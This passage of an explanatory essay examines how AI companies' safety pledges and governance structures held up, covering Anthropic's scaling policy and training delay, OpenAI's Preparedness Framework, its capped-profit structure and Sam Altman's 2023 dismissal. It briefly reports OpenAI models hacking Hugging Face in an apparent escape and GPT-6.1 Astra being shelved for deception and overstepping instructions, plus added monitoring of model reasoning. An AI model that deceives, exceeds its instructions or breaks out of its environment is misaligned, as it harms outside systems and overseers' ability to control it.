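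Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall progress. Anthropic believed, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. METR's criticism may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it might soon meet the threshold. At least Anthropic did not use the ambiguity of its definition to delay the announcement. In July it had narrowed that definition to exclude automation that merely kept progress steady.

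Reviewers can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of its directors.

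The Trust can't veto changes to the policy, although its power over board seats gives it indirect influence. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review and to approve or reject the reviewers. It has more power when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals impose similar risks anyway, because the board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. This requirement partly fills the gap in the table, since it applies when Anthropic wants to keep up with careless competitors. But the trustees would have to refuse approval just when refusing looked most damaging to the company.

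Scrutiny by staff has narrowed slightly. Under Version 3.0, all employees with regular clearance received the full Risk Report. Since July, Anthropic has had to give it to only 200, while the rest see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown.

### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

In June 2026, Anthropic returned to its argument about lone pauses, saying that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field, Quartz reported. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Anthropic considers this hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

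This is a good argument against a long pause by one company. If Anthropic stopped for two years, customers and researchers would go elsewhere, and there is little reason to think its rivals would stop too. It is a weaker argument against pausing for weeks or months, which might use up part of a lead without ending the company's influence.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic makes the rest of the industry safer by staying at the front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy. But rivals that copy a strict promise may also copy its withdrawal. The Future of Life Institute reviewer who thought Anthropic's retreat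 had undermined other companies' frameworks shared this worry.

Critics reply that a promise a company can drop because of competition was never a commitment. They are right in Schelling's sense of the word, since Anthropic had not given up its freedom to choose. No customer, regulator or trustee could hold it to the 2023 text. Anthropic also already had rivals in 2023, and when it promised to pause it must have expected that some of them might not.

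Yet a revocable promise can change behavior until the company revokes it, and this one probably did in 2025. The critics' objection is strongest at the highest thresholds. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026 and announced that it had met the automated research threshold in November, less than nine months later. The promise would have been most valuable in that period.

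Anthropic also removed more than its argument required. The 2024 footnote already allowed an exception for a reckless rival, but pausing remained the default and Anthropic would have had to justify the exception. Version 3 makes continuing the default and requires Anthropic to delay only if the evidence about its competitors meets a high standard. That evidence will usually be unclear, and in those cases the policy now favors continuing rather than pausing.

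### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

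*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers are harder to fake than a statement of concern, since those employees would otherwise have been improving the product.

The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. Although Anthropic had announced that it met the automated research threshold, its competitors were only months behind, so it could hardly claim clear evidence that none would soon catch up. The policy may still have influenced the decision. For that threshold, it recommends much stronger security for model weights and a strong argument that models lack dangerous goals, and Anthropic delayed training to work on those two problems. But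 Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself. If nobody can yet build the strongest safeguards, as Anthropic suspected, the old promise would probably have required a delay much longer than six weeks.

Reputation is at least as good an explanation. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a statement from a coalition of critics saying that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. This criticism threatened Anthropic's reputation for caution, which it relies on partly to recruit people. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

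Government pressure was weaker but growing. Lotz notes that calls for new restrictions on AI were building in Washington, and Amodei used the same essay to propose legislation. He suggested requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Without a legal requirement, Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had credited the company with bold stands "including at substantial cost" but called other decisions deeply disappointing. The delay fits that description. It was real restraint, but the company's current leaders chose it and could have decided otherwise without breaking their policy.

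### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too, because it could be dangerous before release.

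The framework did not specify what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, but OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified them. On paper, that rule is stricter than anything left in Anthropic's policy. But it meant that OpenAI would write the standard while it had a valuable model waiting, which would give it a strong incentive to choose requirements it could meet quickly.

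Another clause says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI can use this clause only after a competitor acts, while Anthropic's version 3 allows for careless competitors in advance. Both companies decide for themselves whether the conditions hold.

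The clause makes the framework less useful as a promise to competitors. A company might promise restraint to reassure others that they can slow down safely. If each company promises restraint only until someone else defects, a single release can end all the promises.

### The slowdown of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after disclosing that its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra's hacking capabilities meet the Critical threshold. It said it was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

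On 18 August OpenAI went further, pausing training of its most advanced models and shifting resources toward safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and said it planned to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

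OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set out the safeguards it would require and had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The launch came at most about five weeks after the first public warning.

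The slowdown was expensive. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 version of ChatGPT because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. The shortage may also be a less flattering reason for OpenAI's talk that month of slowing further, since a company short of computing power gives up less by training fewer models. It explains the August decision less well, because most of the strain came from Astra's users after the launch.

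This is the best public evidence that a safety framework has bound a leading AI company. The framework listed the capability in advance. OpenAI tested for it, acted before it was certain that the model had reached the framework's threshold, and cited the framework's category to explain why. A company without such a policy could have kept the results to itself and continued.

But OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. After the Hugging Face hack, another escape would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation, and perhaps its own computer systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. The framework probably determined what OpenAI tested for and how it labeled the result, while the hack made that result much harder to ignore. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have slowed down over the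 test result without these other pressures.

OpenAI's promise to halt until safeguards existed also led to a shorter halt than it may have suggested in 2025. The company could end the halt by writing the missing safeguards, and did so within weeks. Those safeguards may be good, and the rule was meant to make OpenAI stop and build them. But the rule is weak because OpenAI both set the standard and judged that it had met it. Constantin reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since, and on 1 September it was still referring to the one from April 2025.

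### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for being deceptive and overstepping its instructions. This went further than the August slowdown because OpenAI gave up a finished model instead of holding it until the safeguards were ready.

The framework's role is less clear here, because deception is not one of the three dangers with a threshold. It could have mattered indirectly, since OpenAI had included alignment and monitoring among the safeguards for a Critical model, and a successor to Astra was presumably at least as good at hacking. A model that hacks well and ignores its instructions is far more worrying than a weak one that ignores them. If OpenAI applied its new standard to GPT-6.1 Astra, the safeguards it had written in August led it to give up a model within a month.

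OpenAI also had a commercial interest in shelving the model, and it may have feared another incident like the one in July. There is less evidence that it was seeking praise, since it did not break the news itself, whereas Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay about how the industry should behave. No public evidence suggests that a government asked OpenAI to withhold the model. Most likely, its safety standards and its business interests both favored shelving the model, so the decision was a good one but is a poor test of whether OpenAI would follow those standards if the two conflicted.

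### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its best-known promise under pressure from its staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

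For a while the pledge seems to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not do with AI. Two senior executives, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on military uses a year earlier. Like Anthropic when it withdrew its promise to pause, Google cited competition and needed no outsider's consent. But Anthropic replaced its promise with reports and reviews that let outsiders see some of what it does,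 while Google replaced its list with general language about human oversight and international law, which makes a future breach much harder to identify.

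## How did OpenAI's capped-profit structure work?

Anthropic and Google could withdraw their promises by rewriting documents only they controlled. In 2019, OpenAI's leaders tried to make their own promises harder to withdraw by putting the business under a charity's control and signing contracts that limited what investors could earn. They had spent the previous two years arguing over who should pay for AGI and who should control it.

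### Why a charity wanted investors

Altman, Musk, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015, largely because they didn't want Google to build AGI first. Before OpenAI existed, Altman already wanted to combine a charity with large rewards for staff. In an email earlier in 2015, he suggested giving the technology to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while paying the people who built it "startup-like compensation if it works". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former employees who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the email.

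Musk thought an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably work better, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with him. In the same exchange, Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders announced a $1 billion funding commitment, but the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). Its research was also using far more computing power than the founders had expected. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within a month or two. In July he proposed going from 600 processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs. Donors could cover that, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow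 exponentially and guessed that AGI might require nearly $10 billion of hardware.

OpenAI gave up its purely charitable form before a lack of money had slowed it much. In November 2017 Brockman noted that it needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not speed it up at that point. In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced its for-profit company, Altman told Musk it had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively. The founders wanted investors because they expected to fall behind Google later. They were probably right that keeping up would be expensive. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

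### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it. He asked for a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

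Five days later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also doubted Altman's motives and asked why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

In that email, Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they "thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" That equity did not exist yet. The admission is unusually good evidence of how money can affect the judgment of people building AI, because they wrote it at the time and it made them look bad.

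Brockman's private journal is less clear. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters reports that at the 2026 trial he said a billion dollars would have made the hard work worthwhile. He also agreed that he had paid nothing for his OpenAI stake, then worth nearly $30 billion.

In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a "b-corp" (a public benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence of deceit. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI published more of what he wrote and argued that he was explaining why they should *not* make such a promise. The extra text partly supports OpenAI, because Brockman went on to draft a more honest statement, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

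But in September, Brockman and Altman had both already told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that they wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, according to the trial judge's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Brockman and Altman misled him.

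The journal shows that at least one founder was thinking about a personal fortune while deciding how to structure a charity, which is a good reason to have rules about conflicts of interest. It doesn't show that greed produced the for-profit company, since Musk wanted one as well and the need for computing power was real. Altman testified that the founders felt no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Musk left the board in February 2018, and the structure that followed gave control to the nonprofit's board instead of to any founder.

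### The Charter's promise to stop competing

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published its Charter. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its primary duty was to humanity. It promised to minimize conflicts of interest among staff and backers.

The most demanding promise in OpenAI's charter was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

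OpenAI promised to stop only for a careful developer, so its promise avoids the main objection to pausing alone, which is Anthropic's argument that a careful developer who stops will leave the field to careless ones. By joining the leader, OpenAI would also have left it with one fewer rival, and so more time for safety work. Keeping the promise could have meant giving up OpenAI's whole business. In 2019 it said it would merge with such a project even if its investors got nothing.

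The commitment was still weak by the standards Schelling's work suggests. Its trigger included a probability, but OpenAI itself would have estimated that probability and decided whether a rival shared its values. If two companies each considered itself the careful one, both would carry on. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, which gave its leaders a principled reason to keep going.

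OpenAI does not appear ever to have used the clause. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left it out of the new principles it published in April 2026. For most of the clause's eight years, no company was obviously within two years of AGI, so OpenAI dropped the clause around the time it might have started to matter.

### Who controlled the company

OpenAI LP, the for-profit company that OpenAI announced on 11 March 2019, was a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, the role that makes the decisions in a limited partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, who put in money or work and share the profits. OpenAI moved all its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. The nonprofit received a capped stake in return, at a price based on an independent valuation, plus the right to any profits left after everyone had reached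 their caps.

The nonprofit's board therefore governed a company that did nearly all of OpenAI's work. According to OpenAI (2019), only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors might conflict with the mission, including any decision about paying investors and employees.

The voting rule was a sensible answer to the problem that Brockman and Sutskever had noticed in themselves, but someone still had to decide which questions involved a conflict. A payout obviously did, but the release of a new model could look like an ordinary business decision even if investors stood to gain billions from it. Even with the rule, the independent directors depended largely on executives to tell them what the company was building.

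Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's duty to its Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. In a large purple box at the start of the paperwork, OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research without owing them anything.

Investors who had signed this warning would have found it hard to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. The warning removed one obstacle to restraint but did not require it. Investors could still refuse OpenAI more money, and employees could still leave. The board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, but after it dismissed Altman in November 2023, it had to take him back within a week.

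### How much investors could earn

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. If it came to $300 million, they would keep all of it, as they would in an ordinary company. To reach the cap in ten years, an investment would have to grow by about 58% every year.

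The 100-fold limit applied only to the first round of investment. *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a post on the LessWrong forum, notes that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. The judge's ruling gives the figures for Microsoft, which became by far the largest investor.

| Investment | Amount | Most the investor could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2019 (example) | $10 million | $1 billion | 100 |
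| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

These figures fit Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now". The multiple fell in later rounds, as OpenAI had predicted in 2019.

The earliest investors and employees were first in line for profits, followed by Microsoft, and the nonprofit collected the surplus once they had all reached their caps, according to the research firm Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*. Sacra's account is secondhand, but the ruling confirms that OpenAI had to pay out the total cap, "north of $250 billion", before the nonprofit received any of the surplus. At $25 billion a year, this would have taken at least ten years. The nonprofit could have earned something earlier from its own capped stake.

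### The cap that grew by 20% a year

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not announced this, but the ruling confirms it for Microsoft's 2023 investment, whose $60 billion limit was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. The ruling doesn't show that every other investor had the same terms.

A cap that grows at this rate doubles in a little under four years. After ten increases, Microsoft's limit would have been about $370 billion. After sixteen, it would have exceeded $1.1 trillion, or 111 times the original investment, a looser limit than the first investors had accepted. After 25, it would have been about $5.7 trillion, or 95 times its starting level.

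A fixed cap gives investors a reason to push for early profits, and perhaps for early releases, because a fixed sum is worth less the longer they wait for it. A cap that rises every year weakens that pressure, which is a reasonable argument for letting it grow. But 20% a year is far more than inflation. Over a few decades, such a cap would limit Microsoft's return only if OpenAI did extremely well throughout, and the nonprofit might never have received a surplus from that investment. The 2025 recapitalization removed the caps before the increases had time to matter much.

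### Could a profit cap make OpenAI more careful?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it had capped returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

For example, suppose investors can receive at most $250 billion in total, and OpenAI has two plans. The careful plan will certainly earn $200 billion. The reckless one has a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $500 billion to investors on average, so they would prefer it. With the cap, they get only $250 billion if it succeeds, so it is worth $25 billion to them on average, and they would much prefer the careful plan.

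But few of a company's decisions are like this. Suppose that releasing a model two months early would raise expected profits from $10 billion to $12 billion. Both figures are far below the cap, so investors would keep the whole gain and have the same reason to hurry as the owners of any other company. OpenAI never came near $250 billion in profits while the caps existed, so any effect the caps had on its decisions must have come from expectations about a distant and extremely profitable future.

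The cap also gave the nonprofit a reason to gamble. In the first example, the reckless plan has a 10% chance of bringing the nonprofit $4.75 trillion, while the careful plan brings it no surplus. A board that cared only about money for charity would choose the reckless plan. The arrangement was safe only if the directors put preventing a disaster ahead of funding charity. Their legal duty to the mission gave them reason to do so.

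The cap mainly determined who would keep the profits if OpenAI became one of the richest companies in history. That matters, especially if AGI replaces a lot of human work, but it had little to do with how quickly OpenAI trained and released models or how long it tested them. Those decisions depended on the board's control of the company. OpenAI claimed in the same document that the nonprofit could cancel its obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

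### Keeping AGI out of Microsoft's hands

Microsoft's first investment, in July 2019, gave it the right to sell some of OpenAI's technology, but not AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license any technology if licensing it would be contrary to the mission. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

On paper this was a costlier promise than the cap, because if OpenAI built AGI, its biggest investor, Microsoft, would lose access to its most valuable product. The promise also gave the companies opposing interests in how AGI was defined, since Microsoft would gain from a late declaration and OpenAI from an early one.

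The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows what happened to it. Under a 2023 agreement that The Information later described, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those came to about $100 billion. (This is well below the ruling's $250 billion, perhaps because it left out employees and later investors.)

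That definition made the clause much weaker. The nonprofit could withhold AGI from Microsoft only after OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. The definition also included no test for danger, and a system might be dangerous long before it could earn $100 billion.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This was an improvement in one respect, because OpenAI would no longer judge a question in which it had a huge financial interest. But in April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but not exclusively. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Even at its strongest, the clause had governed only who could sell AGI, not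 whether OpenAI should build it.

### The arguments in 2019

OpenAI argued for the structure on the grounds that every alternative looked worse. A charity could not raise billions of dollars or offer staff shares, and an ordinary company would owe loyalty to shareholders. Altman later recalled someone saying that as a nonprofit "not enough will happen" and as a for-profit "too much will happen". If OpenAI stayed small, Google or another company might build AGI with no cap on profits and no charity in charge.

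The structure raised the money OpenAI needed. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, about a hundred times what the nonprofit had raised in donations. It also accepted limits on its profits, which was a real concession even if the limits were generous.

TechCrunch reported complaints that the first cap was so high that the new company was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have worked just as well. Microsoft accepted a 20-fold cap four months later, which gives this suggestion some support. But Microsoft had other ways to profit, since it also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained the right to sell one of its models, while the first investors had only their shares of a company with no product.

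Musk made a similar point at the trial, saying that capped investments were compatible with a charity unless the limits were so high that profits were effectively unlimited (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, he answered that "it depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). Musk had a reason to draw this distinction in court, because he needed to explain why he had not objected sooner. Altman had sent him a draft of the terms in August 2018, but Musk testified that he had not read the fine print (Reuters, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit*, 2026).

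Others thought OpenAI was taking something that donors had paid for. In March 2018, when Altman shared an early plan for a commercial venture with Microsoft, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal message whether the big donors knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that its staff could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since his company was a potential partner. OpenAI responds that the nonprofit got fair value for what it handed over and kept control of the resulting business.

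The objection that has held up best is that OpenAI could change the rules again. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that the 100-fold cap would not become 1,000-fold, and what would prevent "further slides to for-profitness". OpenAI had left itself room for such changes in its 2019 announcement, where it called its commitment to the mission permanent but said it might "update our implementation as the world changes". The cap and the nonprofit's control were both part of that implementation.

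Investors and employees with shares would have welcomed a looser cap. The public stood to lose from one but had no say in the decision. By February 2022 Altman was sharing plans with Microsoft for a new structure, partly intended to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". In May 2023 he told the Senate that OpenAI's unusual structure, with the nonprofit in full control, kept the company focused on its mission.

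## Why did the board's dismissal of Sam Altman fail?

Six months after Altman praised OpenAI's structure to the Senate, the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed him, which it had the legal right to do. Five days later it reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

### The five days

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever and the three independents signed a document on Thursday 16 November dismissing Altman as chief executive and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology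 officer, interim chief executive.

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he left.

By Saturday, the dismissal threatened to cost employees money. They had been weeks away from selling shares to a group of investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the sale was in doubt. That weekend, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

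Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". According to the texts, she had rehired him, but the board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday Altman and Brockman were set to lead a new Microsoft subsidiary, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire the rest of the staff. Employees circulated a letter telling the directors to reinstate the two men and resign. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" (Data Center Dynamics). More than 500 people signed within hours. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had helped bring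 about the dismissal, also signed, three days after it was announced.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale, worth up to $1 billion or possibly more, was immediately back on track.

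### What the directors had learned

The directors said so little in 2023 that outsiders could only guess at their reasons. Musk's lawsuit produced much better evidence, because most of the people involved testified under oath in 2025 and 2026.

Toner said the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. The independent directors asked him to collect evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

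Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the long memo came from Murati. He had not checked her accounts with the other people they concerned, such as Brockman and OpenAI's lawyer Jason Kwon, because it "didn't occur" to him. He had suggested that the board talk to two other employees, but did not know whether it had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

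The directors also had experiences of their own to go on. In McCauley's deposition, which Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes at length, she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

| Incident | Subject |
|---|---|
| Altman said the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Safety review |
| He did not tell the directors that a GPT-4 test in India had gone ahead without safety board review | Safety review |
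| He allegedly gave a false reason why GPT-4 Turbo could skip safety board review | Safety review |
| He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release | Information |
| He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the nonprofit's board | Board seats |
| He allegedly claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board | Board seats |

The board couldn't stop releases it didn't know about. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology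 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account fits Toner's.

The dispute over adding a safety expert to the board had gone on for months. The board considered four AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, who did not join until September 2026. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to the deadlock and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds.

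Two of the directors who dismissed Altman had reason to think he wanted them off the board. In April 2023 he suggested that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because Quora had a product using AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner thought this was an excuse, since the board had decided that only close involvement with a company training rival models would disqualify a director. That October, Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman then lied to other directors to push her out. But Altman had some grounds for complaint, since Sutskever also thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point supported removing her.

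These disputes help explain why the directors hurried. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. Four of the six votes were enough to remove Altman. If one of his allies had replaced Toner, the vote would probably have been tied three to three.

### The GPT-4 Turbo allegation

Of the six incidents, the one involving GPT-4 Turbo bears most directly on whether OpenAI's safety procedures constrained its chief executive. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

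Murati had checked with Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. If she is right, the procedure worked this time only because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her. Musk's lawyer made the more serious claim in court that Altman had released the model without a safety review, but Murati's testimony contradicts this.

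Murati's evidence is stronger than Sutskever's because she described conversations she took part in. Sutskever admitted that he had known about the matter only secondhand and did not know whether the model had been through the review. Murati now runs a competing company, so her account calls for some caution, but the directors had seen screenshots about the episode before they voted. Her testimony doesn't prove that Altman meant to deceive her, because he could have misunderstood the legal advice.

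### The case for Altman

Altman denied that the board had dismissed him for lying. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), he blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. According to Quartz, he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that he had not seen coming, and said the directors had offered little explanation beyond his supposed lack of candor.

The directors did not give Altman a fair hearing. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner confirmed neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to tell their side, and that the board had not looked at their personnel files or sought the views of Microsoft or any other investor. Some of the disputed incidents might have had innocent explanations, which the directors did not hear before they voted.

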